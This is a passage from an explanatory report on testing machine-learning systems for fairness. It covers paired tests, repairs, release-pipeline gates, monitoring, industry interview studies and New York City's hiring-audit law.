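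### What the paired test misses

The CV test would pass a tool that ignores names but penalises something more common in one group. *Fairness Invariants* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of a program that hires people based on their college's rank, where 1 is best, and their years of experience. The program accepts anyone from a top-five college and anyone whose years of experience minus college rank is more than −5.

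In one example, a hiring program scores applicants by subtracting their college's rank from their years of experience. An applicant with 13 years' experience from a college ranked 16th scores 13 − 16 = −3, and the program hires her. Members of one ethnic group in the example attend colleges ranked five places lower. If she had belonged to that group, she would have scored 13 − 21 = −8, and the program would have rejected her. The program never reads ethnicity, so a test that changes only ethnicity will always pass. Akash and colleagues changed the college rank as well and found different decisions in 2,250 of 30,000 pairs.

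To write that better test, someone needs the domain knowledge to say how much ethnicity affects which colleges people attend. Someone also has to decide whether an employer can fairly consider college rank. If so, the 2,250 pairs may not count as bugs.

Linked fields, like those behind the "female husband" in the income data, can make a test wrongly fail or wrongly pass. In one version of *FairLay-ML*, 21 of the 58 failures in simple paired tests were false alarms, and 16 of the 42 passes should have failed. These error rates are higher than those described earlier.

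### Finding the cause and repairing it

The bug report shows that a name lowered one applicant's score by five points, but not why. The model might have learned from biased hiring decisions, or the program that reads the CVs might handle unfamiliar names badly. A tester can narrow this down a little, for instance by trying initials instead of first names, but finding the cause inside a model usually takes a specialist.

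For example, Akash and colleagues labelled each pair of applicants as fair or unfair, then trained a second model, a decision tree, to predict which applicants would be in the unfair pairs. They extracted 97 readable rules from the tree, and these covered 98% of the unfair pairs. One rule picked out people with 12 to 15 years' experience whose college ranked about 15th to 17th, when the other applicant in the pair had a college ranked about 18th to 23rd. Using the rules to intercept risky decisions cut the number of unfair pairs from 2,250 to two.

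A repair that seemed simpler, replacing the program with an ordinary decision tree trained on the altered data, increased the number of unfair pairs to 2,430. On neural networks, where nobody knows the true cause of the discrimination in advance, the rules removed between 40% and 70% of the discriminatory decisions. A tester with no machine-learning background would struggle to choose among such methods, but could read the rules, check whether they describe plausible applicants, and write more tests for the people they cover.

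Retesting after a repair is ordinary testing work again, as long as the tester adds new cases. *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) describes a sentiment model that wrongly treated neutral statements about immigration as negative. After Ribeiro and Lundberg retrained it on the failing examples, it often labelled even strongly negative statements about immigration as neutral. Rerunning the original tests would not have revealed the new error, because the model now passed them.

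### Training, pictures and partners

A company could train its testers, but the value of the training depends on what it covers. Balayn and colleagues found that four participants who had learned about toolkits in machine-learning ethics courses mentioned no harms in the interview, while one who had studied real cases identified several. These are far too few people for a reliable comparison, but other interviews fit the pattern. All ten participants who had discussed fairness with researchers or colleagues from other disciplines judged metrics by the situation, but half of those who had learned about metrics mainly from code looked at every metric without thinking about what it meant. Some newcomers said they had learned more from the interviewers' questions than from the toolkit.

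A course for testers could therefore start with a past failure, such as Amazon's delivery service, and ask them to write a test that would have caught it. They would need some statistics and should know what a proxy is, but could skip most of how models are trained. Balayn and colleagues interviewed only people who build, deploy or evaluate models, so the course would still need a trial with testers.

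Visual explanations are meant to make the model easier to understand. Six of Deng and colleagues' 11 participants praised the Fairlearn dashboard, which its developers have since dropped. One had been uneasy about a toolkit that changed the data invisibly, but relaxed after seeing the charts. FairLay-ML goes further by showing how much each feature influenced a decision and letting the user edit a person's details to see how the decision changes.

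In the FairLay-ML study, 17 students took a man with a favourable prediction, made him female and tried to make the prediction unfavourable by changing up to seven features. Nine succeeded. Other students then gave 12 assessments of the results. In all 12 they judged that the altered person could exist, but in six they judged that the person was no longer similar to the original, for example because the education level had changed. The display helped people find a different result, but not judge whether the comparison was fair. The study had no group without the tool, so it doesn't show how much the display helped.

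Pairing a tester with a data scientist is probably the most practical way to cover all eight steps. In the hiring example, the tester could write the CVs, choose the names with colleagues' help and report the failures. The data scientist could point out likely proxies, look for the cause and repair the model. The tester would then run the old pairs again, along with some new ones. Deng and colleagues' participants wanted this kind of help from people who knew the schools, and four of the 11 wanted to show their analysis to domain experts. Neither Deng and colleagues nor Balayn and colleagues studied a tester and a data scientist working together, so how well it works still needs to be measured. Most of Balayn and colleagues' participants also made little effort to seek out other people, which suggests that a manager would have to set up the partnership.

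### Getting help from a language model

Language models can already do much of the programming. The best evidence about people without technical training comes from AdaTest, a tool that Ribeiro and Lundberg built around GPT-3, a 2020 model. The user supplies a few tests, and GPT-3 writes many similar ones. AdaTest runs these on the software and shows the user the ones most likely to be failures. The user keeps the valid tests, which then guide the next round.

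Ribeiro and Lundberg recruited 24 Americans, half progressive and half conservative, with no background in programming, data science or machine learning. The participants tried to find harmless political statements that an automated moderation service would label toxic. For each of two topics, they spent five minutes writing their own statements and then ten minutes using AdaTest. They found about ten times as many failures per minute with AdaTest. Since everyone wrote their own statements first, practice may explain part of the improvement, but hardly all of it.

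Participants tested statements from their own side of politics and also pretended to be someone from the other side. Six other people judged whether they could imagine posting the statements that matched their own politics. They accepted statements about twice as often when the writer shared the viewpoint as when the writer was pretending. GPT-3 supplied most of the ideas in both cases, but people were better at recognising a realistic example when it concerned a group they belonged to. A company that relies on a language model for test ideas still needs people from the affected groups to review those ideas.

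*Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (2023) describes AdaTest++, an extended version of the tool. Its users examined GPT-3 and Microsoft's Azure sentiment service and found failures on 26 topics.

GPT-3 only suggested text, but a current assistant can write the CV script, run it and draft the bug report, so these early studies probably understate how much work a tester can hand over. They are weaker evidence of how well current models choose realistic pairs or identify a proxy.

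Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied bias repair with newer models in *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*. They compared eight established machine-learning methods for reducing bias with eight methods that ask a language model to make the decisions itself. The language-model methods gave the model the records of 16 people with known outcomes, chosen in most of the methods to encourage fairness, and asked it to predict the outcome for another person. The established methods were more accurate than GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, and left gaps between groups that were about half as large on average. They also did better than GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-Max-Thinking, with a statistically significant advantage in 46 of 56 comparisons.

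Earlier studies reported better results for language models, partly because they used test sets with equal numbers from each group and equal numbers of good and bad outcomes. When Li and colleagues switched to the natural proportions, the average gap in favourable predictions more than doubled. A tester can catch this mistake by checking whether the test set resembles the people who use the system.

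Language models might still help testers with repairs. Li and colleagues tested them as replacements for the decision system, whereas a tester would more likely ask an assistant to apply one of the established methods. The tester would still need a way to check the assistant's work without reading its code. The tester could build a dummy screening tool that deducts five points for certain names and see whether the assistant's test detects the deduction, then try a dummy that ignores names and deducts points for career breaks.

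## Fitting fairness checks into the release pipeline

A paired test of a CV screener covers only the version the tester tried. If the company retrains the model, somebody has to run the test again. Software teams solve this for ordinary tests with a release pipeline, an automated sequence that builds, tests and deploys software. It is often called CI/CD (continuous integration and continuous delivery). Fairness checks could go in the same pipeline. In Deng and colleagues' study, 10 of the 11 participants required a toolkit that would integrate easily with their existing work.

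### From a change to a release

Suppose a programmer at a lender edits the code that reads applicants' salaries and submits the change to the team's shared repository. A server builds the software and runs the unit tests. If they pass, a colleague reviews the change and merges it. The server then installs the new version on a test machine and runs slower tests of the whole system. If those pass too, the pipeline deploys the version to customers, and monitoring software checks for errors.

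A machine-learning system can also change without any edit to the code. New data arrive, a training program fits a new model to them, and a script measures the model's accuracy before the pipeline deploys it. A fairness check could run at any of five points:

| Point | What the team can test | Who is likely to see the result | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data arrive | Group sizes, missing labels, skewed outcomes | Data scientists | Getting the group labels |
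| In the code editor | What a model might learn from the data | The person editing | A minute or two of waiting |
| Code is merged | Data-preparation code, a few paired tests | Programmers and reviewers | A delay to every change |
| Before deployment | The finished system, on a full test set | Testers, data scientists and the release manager | Minutes or hours, and perhaps a late release |
| Live monitoring | Real decisions about real people | Operations staff | Storing the data and investigating alerts |

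Checks that run at each merge have to be quick. Bernardo, da Costa and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Integration Practices in Machine Learning Projects*, surveyed 155 practitioners from 47 projects, and 69% considered short builds important. The usual limit is about ten minutes, but 75% expected builds to take longer in machine-learning projects than in others. The CV test described earlier submits 200 CVs under three names each. If the screener takes five seconds per submission and handles them one at a time, the test takes 50 minutes. A team could run 20 of the CVs at each merge, which takes five minutes, and all 200 before deployment.

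The check before deployment suits testers best. By then they have a complete system to test, and they often test new versions at that stage anyway.

### A check in the code editor

*FairLint-DL* (Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari, 2026) describes an extension for the VS Code editor that looks for bias before a team has trained its model. The user right-clicks a data file, selects the outcome column and confirms the sensitive attributes, which the tool guesses from the column names. The tool then trains a small neural network on the data and tests it. Training adds about 77 seconds to the first run. Once the network is saved, a full analysis takes about 12 seconds.

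The network stands in for the team's own model, so a warning indicates what a model could learn from the data, not what the team's model will do. Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari haven't yet compared the network with other kinds of model, such as gradient-boosted trees.

They tried the tool on three public datasets:

| | Adult (incomes) | German Credit | Bank Marketing |
|---|---|---|---|
| People flagged as individually discriminated against | 96% | 100% | 52% |
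| Average disparate impact ratio | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Overall score out of 100 | 41 | 46 | 75 |

On German Credit, the tool flagged all 200 people it examined, although the ratio of 0.94 easily passes the four-fifths rule. Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari present this as a case where individual and group fairness disagree. Their formulas suggest a simpler explanation. For each person, the tool varies the age and sex, averages the network's predicted probabilities to get $\bar p$, and computes the entropy

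$H=-\bar p\log_2\bar p-(1-\bar p)\log_2(1-\bar p)$,

which measures uncertainty on a scale from 0 to 1 bit. It flags anyone above 0.1 bits. Suppose the network gives an applicant a 65% chance of being a good credit risk whatever their age and sex. The entropy is 0.93 bits, so the tool flags this applicant even though age and sex made no difference. In fact, it flags anyone whose average probability is between about 1.3% and 98.7%.

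The average entropy on German Credit was 0.935, about what a network with uncertain but unbiased predictions would produce. The ratio, as defined in the paper, divides each person's lowest probability across the variations by their highest, so it doesn't compare groups. It was below 0.8 for only 3.5% of people. Age and sex therefore seem to have had little effect on most predictions, although a small effect can still change a decision near the cut-off.

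The overall score combines five measures using weights that users can't change. Bank Marketing scored best partly because the network predicted the most common outcome for nearly everyone, which leaves almost no gap between groups. A tester could run this tool without writing code, but would need to understand its formulas well to know which warnings to pass on.

### A release gate, worked through

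A release gate is an automated check in the pipeline that blocks a release when the check fails. It needs a metric, a threshold, a test set and an action on failure. The lender's written requirement already supplies the metric and the threshold. The approval ratio must be at least 0.8, and the check fails only if the whole 95% interval is below 0.8.

The test set takes more thought, because the requirement covers decisions the system made during a quarter, and a new version hasn't made any. The pipeline can instead submit last quarter's 1,000 applications to the new version and record what it would have decided. The gate then works like this:

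1. It counts the applicants, 600 men and 400 women. Both groups exceed the minimum of 200.
2. It finds that the new version would approve 330 men (55%) and 148 women (37%).
3. It calculates a ratio of 0.67, with an interval from 0.58 to 0.78.
4. The whole interval is below 0.8, so the gate reports a failure and the pipeline stops.
5. The pipeline leaves the old version in service and opens a bug report with the figures, the model's version number and the name of the test set.

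Keeping the old version in service is a safe response to most bugs because that version is known to work. Here, however, the old version had a ratio of 0.78, so customers keep a system that is less unequal than the new one but may still be unfair.

If a group is too small, the gate returns "too few data", and the team has to decide in advance whether that result blocks the release. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies of how teams turn principles such as fairness into working controls. One design it describes is "fail-closed", where missing evidence blocks the release. Another adjusts the gate to the risk, so that a high-risk model needs a fairness evaluation and a person's approval while a low-risk one gets a lighter check.

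A release gate that checks only a ratio between groups can pass a bad model. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* describes a model that predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest. After a fairness repair, the ratio was 0.97. But the repaired model predicted that about 40% of borrowers in every income band would default. The original model had predicted less than 4% overall, and the true rate was 20%. Part of the increase came from a change in what the model was optimised for, not from the fairness constraint. Either way, a gate should also check each group's approval rate and the model's accuracy.

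Without a minimum group size, the result of a fairness check can depend on a few people. The same study tested a reoffending model on data that included seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. The largest gap in error rates between any two groups was 100 percentage points, but it fell to 30 points when the researcher left out groups with fewer than 30 people.

### Why gates raise false alarms

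Suppose the lender uses three metrics to compare six pairs of groups, which makes 18 checks, and each check has a 5% chance of failing a version that meets the requirement. If the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false failure is

$1-0.95^{18}\approx0.60$.

With one release a month, the gate would wrongly block about seven releases a year. The real figure would be lower because checks that use the same decisions overlap, but it would still be high enough to annoy people. Nirujan and colleagues report that repeated alerts with no clear action lead some teams to ignore their monitoring or switch it off.

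The team could make each check stricter. Dividing the 5% by 18 gives each check a 0.28% chance of a false failure and brings the chance for the whole gate back down to about 5%. But the gate would then miss more real problems. A check with enough data to detect a certain gap 80% of the time at the 5% level would detect it only about 42% of the time at the stricter level. Getting back to 80% would take nearly twice as much data.

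Alternatively, the gate could repeat any failed check on fresh records and block the release only if the check fails again. The whole gate then has about a 4% chance of a false alarm, and each check detects the same real gap 64% of the time. The records need to be fresh because rerunning the same model on the same records usually gives the same result.

The easiest option is to let one or two checks block a release and have the others only issue warnings. Someone then has to choose which comparisons matter most, which is the same kind of decision as writing the requirement.

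### A pipeline that blocks unfair models

*Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (Hossain, Khan and colleagues, March 2026) describes an automatic gate for models that predict heart disease. The gate blocks deployment if the rates of positive predictions, true positives or false positives differ between men and women by more than five percentage points. The fairness audit takes 41 seconds per model run, which Hossain and colleagues estimate is less than 5% of typical training time. Computing time is therefore unlikely to be the reason teams leave such checks out of their pipelines.

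The first model had a 31-point gap in positive predictions. Giving some training records more weight than others reduced the gap to four points, and the model passed, but its accuracy fell from 88% to 86%. Two models trained on a larger dataset of 70,000 people passed without repair.

The main dataset has only 303 patients, and the gate used a fifth of them, about 61. If 20 of those were women, a single changed prediction would move the women's rate by five points, the largest gap the gate allows. The gate checked for gaps only by sex, and the 30 days of monitoring after deployment were simulated. The paper reports a "production" gap of seven points and calls it compliant, even though it exceeds that limit.

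Some of the figures are hard to reconcile. Before the repair, the error rates for men and women were reportedly equal, so by the formula given earlier for approval gaps, the whole 31-point gap came from a difference in how often men and women had heart disease. After the repair, the reported gaps are four points in positive predictions and three in error rates. Nearly half the patients in this dataset have heart disease. On the same patients, a model could get both gaps this small only if it distinguished sick people from healthy ones badly, with an accuracy below about 70%, but the reported accuracy is 86%. The figures may come from different subsets of patients.

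The equal error rates also raise doubts about the gate's rule. The gate rejected a model that made mistakes equally often for men and women, because the model predicted heart disease more often in the sex that had it more often. A doctor would certainly question that rule, and a tester could do so without machine-learning expertise.

### When the model changes but the code doesn't

Training usually involves random choices, such as the order of the training records, which are determined by a number called the seed. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) trained a speech-recognition model six times, changing only the seed. For Black speakers, the group the model served worst, results varied 2.7 times as widely between runs as the confidence interval from a single run would suggest. That interval covers chance variation in the test data, not in training. A team therefore has to test every retrained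 model, even if it has already approved the training program.

Fairness repairs can also introduce randomness. The study of post-processing constraints used Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer, which sets different cut-offs for different groups and makes some decisions at random. Identical runs produced different outputs until the researcher set a seed each time the program made predictions. A tester who can't reproduce a fairness bug should ask whether every step has a fixed seed.

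The hardware and number format can also affect whether a model passes a fairness audit. To save money, companies often run language models with less precise arithmetic than they used in testing. Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, had a 24-billion-parameter model classify people as employed or not. When they switched to a compressed 8-bit format, the model selected 54% of people instead of 45%, and the gap between the sexes fell from 5.7 to 4.2 percentage points. With a tolerance of five points, the model failed the audit at full precision but passed once compressed.

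The compressed model wasn't shown to be fairer. It failed the same test when Zhang and Chu made it select the same number of people as the original. At the original cut-offs, chance could explain every pass or fail that changed between formats, and no verdict under the four-fifths rule changed. Smaller differences in arithmetic that left the model itself unchanged almost never mattered. A team can avoid most of these problems by testing the configuration that customers will use and treating results near the threshold as uncertain.

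A gate for a chatbot also has to allow for answers that vary by chance. Suppose the chatbot's decision about a refund changes 3% of the time when a tester sends an identical message twice. If a gate submits 200 pairs of messages and requires the decisions in every pair to match, a perfectly fair chatbot will fail 99.8% of the time. If the gate instead fails the chatbot only when the decisions differ in 12 or more pairs, chance alone will cause a failure about 2% of the time. The team has to measure the rate of chance variation again whenever it changes the model or its settings.

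### Monitoring after release

A system's results can become less equal even if the model stays the same. Suppose the lender's new advertising attracts more women on lower incomes, so that 100 of the next 400 female applicants earn over £30,000, down from 160. The model still approves 70% of higher earners and 25% of other applicants. It now approves 145 of the women, or 36%, and the ratio drops from 0.78 to 0.66. An alert is appropriate, but retraining the model may not help, because the drop came from a change in the applicants.

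Many teams watch for data drift, a change in the inputs a system receives. Hossain and colleagues retrain their model when the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest difference between the old and new cumulative distributions, exceeds 0.20. This check can miss a change in a small group. If a group makes up 5% of applicants and only that group's incomes change, the statistic can't exceed 0.05, so even a drastic change won't trigger retraining.

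Monitoring the fairness metric directly is better. Amazon's SageMaker Clarify service recalculates bias metrics at set intervals and sends an alert when the confidence interval falls outside an allowed range. The study of post-processing constraints tried CUSUM, a method that accumulates evidence over time. Each month, it adds the amount by which the gap exceeds 11 points to a running total, and it sends an alert once the total passes ten points. A gap that stays at 13 points adds two points a month and triggers an alert in the sixth month. A monitor that judged each month separately would probably miss this gap, since the confidence interval from 1,000 decisions extends about six points either way. CUSUM's drawback is that chance variation can also accumulate.

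In a simulation with 21 repaired models, the monitor flagged nine almost immediately because the repair had never brought the gap under ten points. It flagged another five within eight steps after the researcher began worsening their results. It never flagged the other seven. Nobody has yet validated the monitor on a live system.

Error rates take longer to monitor because the true outcomes arrive late, and in medicine they may never be known. Nirujan and colleagues point out that if a warning leads doctors to treat a patient successfully, the records won't show whether the warning was right.

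### Components bought from outside

A team that buys a model can test it as a black box, but can't retrain it or look for the cause of a failure. The supplier may also change the model without the team knowing. A sensible precaution is to run the same test cases every day and compare the answers with the previous day's. If the answers get worse, the team can stop using the product or, if the contract allows it, delay an upgrade, but it can't block the supplier's release.

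It can also adjust the model's outputs. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tried six ways of doing this on 168,550 student records from an Ontario college. The system predicted which students would finish their courses, so that advisers could contact the others. The researchers used a research model but treated it like a commercial one, whose design a college could not see and which it could not retrain.

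The adjustments moved errors from some groups of students to others without consistently reducing the gaps. Two helped groups that were already doing well, because the researchers' code used group size to decide which groups were disadvantaged. The title refers to cases where the fairness metrics on a dashboard improve while the errors that students experience stay the same or get worse. A tester could guard against this by reporting, for each group, how many struggling students the system missed and how many successful students it flagged.

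The study covers one college and a simulated contract, so other buyers may get better results. The two misdirected adjustments are still a useful warning, because a college that saw only the dashboard might have missed them.

### Whether a repair survives new data

When a gate blocks a model, the team has to repair it, and the repair may work only on the data the team had at the time. Whether the repair helps also depends on how large the gap in favourable or unfavourable predictions was beforehand. In the study of post-processing constraints, ThresholdOptimizer narrowed the gap in 9 of 14 cases where the gap had been above 20 points, but widened it in three of four cases where it had been below five. Most of the failures with large gaps came from tiny groups that distorted the measurement. A pipeline that automatically applied this repair to every model would probably make some nearly fair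 models less fair.

Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices*, examined whether fairness practices still work when the data change slightly. Their tool first infers a causal graph, a map of which attributes influence which others. The data usually don't settle the direction of every arrow in the graph. In census income data, for instance, the arrow between gender and occupation could point either way. The tool uses each possible graph to generate artificial datasets that resemble the original, then searches for two on which the same practice has conflicting effects.

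They tested two repairs on five datasets with three types of model, giving 15 combinations for each repair. ThresholdOptimizer gave consistent results in five combinations, and calibrated equalized odds, which changes some predictions to balance error rates, in only two. On heart-disease data, ThresholdOptimizer changed the gap in true positive rates by between 3 and 25 points across similar datasets.

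The tool searches for datasets that break the repairs, so these results don't mean that the repairs usually fail in practice. The method also assumes that the data include every important common cause, which is rarely certain. Still, the results give teams a reason to repeat fairness tests whenever the data change. Monjezi and colleagues suggest treating these as regression tests, which check that a change hasn't broken something that used to work. Testers already maintain regression tests for ordinary software, and they could add a test for each past fairness failure without knowing how the repair works.

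### Do companies use these checks?

Most of the technology is available, since any pipeline that can stop for a failed unit test can also stop for a low approval ratio. However, evidence that teams run fairness checks this way is limited. Nirujan and colleagues found that many of the 44 studies they reviewed proposed designs or prototypes, but few evaluated them in realistic production settings. Ramadan and colleagues want the tests generated from their planned template to run automatically in the pipeline.

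Many machine-learning projects have no release pipeline to add fairness checks to. Bernardo and colleagues cite a 2022 analysis of 4,031 machine-learning projects on GitHub, which found that only 37% had adopted a continuous integration service. Fairness is also a small part of the testing that projects do. *An empirical study of testing machine learning in the wild* (2023) examined 11 open-source projects and reported bias and fairness testing at 6% in recommendation systems and 3.9% in computer vision.

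Projects that use fairness libraries don't necessarily make the checks routine. Of the 204 projects that Das and colleagues studied, 66% used a library on the labelled data, 63% before training and 43% after evaluating the model, and many used one at several stages. Those figures don't show whether a bad result could stop a release. In another study, described by Nirujan and colleagues, developers of 85 projects that use libraries such as Fairlearn mostly logged technical information such as training metrics and rarely recorded fairness measures. Without such records, a tester can't compare the fairness of this release with that of the last one.

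Industry writing covers fairness monitoring more than fairness testing. Nguyen et al. (2025), in *A Gray Literature Study on Fairness Requirements in AI-enabled Software Engineering*, reviewed material published outside academic journals and found 31 passages about monitoring and evaluating fairness but only nine about fairness testing. These passages may describe what people recommend rather than what they do.

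This evidence comes mainly from public code and publications, and companies may have private gates that nobody has written about. None of these studies describes a company whose automated fairness gate blocked a release. The closest example is in Andrus and colleagues' study, where compliance teams could stop a model, but they made those decisions themselves rather than through an automated check.

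The best-documented failure is a model for detecting welfare fraud that Amsterdam began experimenting with in 2021. *Inside Amsterdam's 'Responsible' Algorithm* (Rainforest Journalism Fund, 2025) reports that the model gave biased results in testing, so the city revised it and tried it in a live pilot. Some biases remained in the pilot, including one against women, and the city abandoned the system. Lighthouse Reports, which investigated the case, says the work took five years and cost hundreds of thousands of euros. The city had hired consultants, audited the model extensively and asked welfare recipients for feedback, but it only learned from the live pilot that its revisions hadn't worked well enough.

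## Who is responsible, and what happens under deadlines

A release gate can stop an unfair model only if someone builds it, keeps its test data up to date and has the authority to hold back a release. Most teams know who does those jobs for checks on crashes or slow pages. Responsibility for fairness checks is often unclear, and only 5 of 31 respondents to Deng and colleagues' survey had a defined fairness process. The interview studies by Andrus, Holstein and Boufaied and their colleagues list no testers among their interviewees, so they can't show how testers see the question of who is responsible.

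### Four projects at one company

The study by de Souza Santos and colleagues did include testers. It covered one South American software company with 1,200 employees, more than 70 teams, and clients in the Americas, Europe and Asia. The interviewees worked on four AI projects: an app that translates sign language into Portuguese text, predictive models for the oil and energy industry, language models for education, and facial recognition.

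The researchers started with testers, since testing is their job, then also invited data scientists, programmers and designers after learning that they were checking for bias too. The final group had nine data scientists, four testers, four designers, three programmers, a researcher and a manager. The interviews took place in June and early July 2024 and lasted 15 to 25 minutes each, for a total of about five and a half to nine hours.

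The paper reports 22 participants, but the conference abstract by de Souza Santos and colleagues reports 25. The paper's tables add up to 22, as do its three rounds of interviews (seven, seven and eight people). But most of its percentages fit 25. For example, it gives two people with disabilities as 8% of the group, which would be 9% of 22. Perhaps the researchers dropped three interviews late in the study and didn't update every figure. The difference doesn't affect the findings, because the paper doesn't count how many people reported each practice or problem.

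### What the teams checked

The researchers sorted the teams' checks into three kinds. The first covered diversity and inclusivity. One participant described introducing people with different skin tones and watching how the algorithm responded, and another used examples of people with reduced mobility. The second covered the model's consistency, such as whether it still gave good results on new data. The third covered whether the training data were balanced.

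A consistency check becomes a fairness test only if someone compares groups, for example by testing whether facial recognition works equally well in poor light for people with dark and light skin. Several participants said they hadn't thoroughly tested how their models respond to large changes in the data, and one gave lighting as an example.

The paper describes four strategies, most of them ad hoc:

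| Strategy | What people did | Who did it |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated testing and adjustment | Ran test scenarios, collected feedback from users or customers, then changed the model or the data | Mainly data scientists, with testers helping to define scenarios |
| Altering or simulating data | Changed shirts, positions and features of people's hands in images; created images with different lighting | Testers' expertise often guided the choice of data |
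| Metrics | Measured accuracy, precision and recall; ran A/B tests, which compare results under two conditions | Mainly data scientists and programmers |
| Specific tools | Generated examples of underrepresented people; used GPT models to find patterns in data | The paper doesn't specify |

Much of this work was closer to repair than to testing. The participant who changed the shirts and hands did so to reduce bias, and another created synthetic images to enlarge the training set. These changes may well have made the models fairer, but the teams would have needed a separate test to find out. The metrics mostly measured overall performance, though at least one participant warned that accuracy can mislead when the data are unbalanced. Another used A/B tests to look for bias against particular groups of users.

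Participants also described five main difficulties. They had too little time and too little data about some groups. They lacked specialised tools and clear metrics. Their teams lacked diversity and experience with fairness, and many people had never tested an AI system. Finally, the models were hard to understand and sometimes gave meaningless answers. The paper calls this last problem "model interoperability", but the description fits interpretability, the ability to understand how a model reaches its decisions.

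### Why the testers had a small part

De Souza Santos and colleagues conclude that fairness testing at the company depended on data scientists and programmers, with little involvement from testers. They attribute this to the methods in use, which focus mainly on designing datasets and evaluating models. In their view, teams therefore make critical decisions about fairness without fully using testers' knowledge.

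In the sign-language project, for example, a tester might suggest trying the app with someone who is missing a finger. A data scientist would then find or create the images, run them through the model and decide, without the tester's input, whether the result was good enough.

The explanation is plausible, but it only describes the methods this company used, not why the company chose them. A tester could have filmed two people making the same signs and compared the app's translations without seeing the training data. Part of the reason may be that testers often receive little or no training in fairness, as the paper also reports.

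The paper gives little direct evidence for its explanation. Its quotations are labelled with participant numbers but not job titles, so readers can't tell which ones came from the four testers. The interviewers asked who was responsible for testing bias, but the paper doesn't report how many people named a tester, a data scientist or nobody.

The analysis may also have missed some answers about who does fairness testing. GPT-4 Omni, a 2024 language model, made the first pass through the transcripts. The researchers instructed it to extract what teams test, how they test it, what they avoid testing, their experiences and their challenges, but not who does the work. They revised its output by hand and checked a random 20% of the extracted quotations against the transcripts, which would catch an invented quotation but not a relevant passage the model had skipped. They had first refined the instructions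 on a test set of transcripts, and they compared the interviews with test plans and internal documents, so the general picture is probably right for this company. But it would be risky to assume the same division of labour elsewhere based on four testers.

### How a fairness check loses its place in the plan

Suppose four people at the lender have 40 working days between them in each two-week cycle. The product manager plans 36 days of features and fixes and leaves four days for a fairness check on the new model. If this work takes 10% longer than planned, as is common, it uses up 3.6 of the four days. The check then shrinks to a morning's work or disappears, even though nobody decided that fairness didn't matter.

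A team that is running late could cut a feature instead of the fairness check, but every feature has a client who asked for it and a written description of what it should do. If the fairness check has no written requirement, a tester can't report its absence as a failure. If it has no owner, nobody argues for it at the planning meeting, and if it isn't a condition of release, the software can ship without it. Clients also complain about a missing feature within days, whereas a rejected borrower can't know how the lender treated a similar applicant, so the team can skip the check again in the next cycle.

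Fixing only one of these gaps may not help much. Without a written requirement, an owner can only oppose a client's request with an opinion. If the team writes a requirement but can release without meeting it, the failure goes on a list of known problems. If nobody owns the release gate, the team is likely to turn it off after the first false alarm and leave it off.

Several participants in the South American study described this kind of pressure. One said that "great pressure to deliver quick results" had impaired the team's analysis of bias. Another said the pressure had kept them from investigating some bias issues in depth.

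Boufaied and colleagues asked their 26 participants how they traded fairness off against performance, usability and deadlines. Sixteen left fairness out of the decision, six treated it as negotiable and four put it first. When fairness competed with missing features, 16 put the features first, five put fairness first or gave the two equal priority, three ignored fairness, and for two the choice depended on the feature. These counts are approximate because the paper lists a couple of people under two headings.

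A senior AI researcher called fairness "the last priority" and "a cherry on top of the cake". An AI engineer said their team talks to the client when it needs more time but doesn't measure fairness, because its main concern is performance. One of the people who treated fairness as negotiable, a computer vision engineer, would meet the deadline but tell the supervisor or customer that some fairness issues were unresolved.

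The minority who put fairness first were willing to move the deadline. An AI consultant said, "If I cannot guarantee it, I extend deadlines." A machine-learning researcher ranked fairness first, then performance, and would extend the deadline if really necessary. The third person the paper identifies is a professor. People in these jobs may have more control over their deadlines than an engineer in a product team, but the researchers found no meaningful differences between roles, and four people are too few to tell. These answers are also self-reported, and someone who says fairness comes first may find that harder to act on in the last week of a project.

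Only one of the 26 named lack of time as a challenge in applying fairness. A machine-learning developer's comment may explain why: "we didn't have a requirement for fairness, so there wasn't a trade off". Teams that never planned to work on fairness wouldn't notice running out of time for it. At the South American company, where teams were trying to check for bias, lack of time was one of the main complaints.

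The same developer's employer did have a document about fairness, which a "regulatory person" had prepared as part of an ethics approval. But none of that work reached the developer, who had no fairness requirement, no technique for promoting fairness and no metric except accuracy.

Expertise didn't stop participants from leaving fairness out under deadlines either. The data science manager who compared groups with Fairlearn was the most thorough participant in the study, and also kept a fairness requirements document and recorded the work in Jira. Yet the paper lists this manager among those who left fairness out. The manager explained that fairness would lose priority unless someone explicitly framed it as a product requirement.

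People who can move a deadline were seldom involved in interpreting fairness requirements. Nine participants said technical or subject experts did this, seven mentioned teams drawn from several jobs, and only four mentioned managers or other leaders. Managers have a reason to take part if a client or a regulator demands fairness. In Andrus and colleagues' study, the compliance teams that could send a model back worked at financial firms, where regulators already took an interest in discrimination.

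### New York City's audit law

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers from using an automated hiring or promotion tool without a bias audit. It covers tools that substantially assist or replace a person's judgement, so it would cover a CV screener that decides which applicants a recruiter sees.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law and explains it in a set of official answers, DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). The law took effect in January 2023, and enforcement began on 5 July that year. An employer or employment agency has to do three things:

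- Make sure that an independent auditor has examined the tool within the past year. The auditor must at least calculate selection or scoring rates, and the ratios between them, by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two.
- Publish a summary of the results, including the source of the data and the number of people in each category.
- Tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

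The employer is responsible for having the tool audited. The company that built it may commission an audit but isn't responsible for doing so. A tester at either company can't act as the auditor, since the law excludes anyone who works for them or who helped to develop, distribute or use the tool. DCWP repeated the point when it briefed the audit industry.

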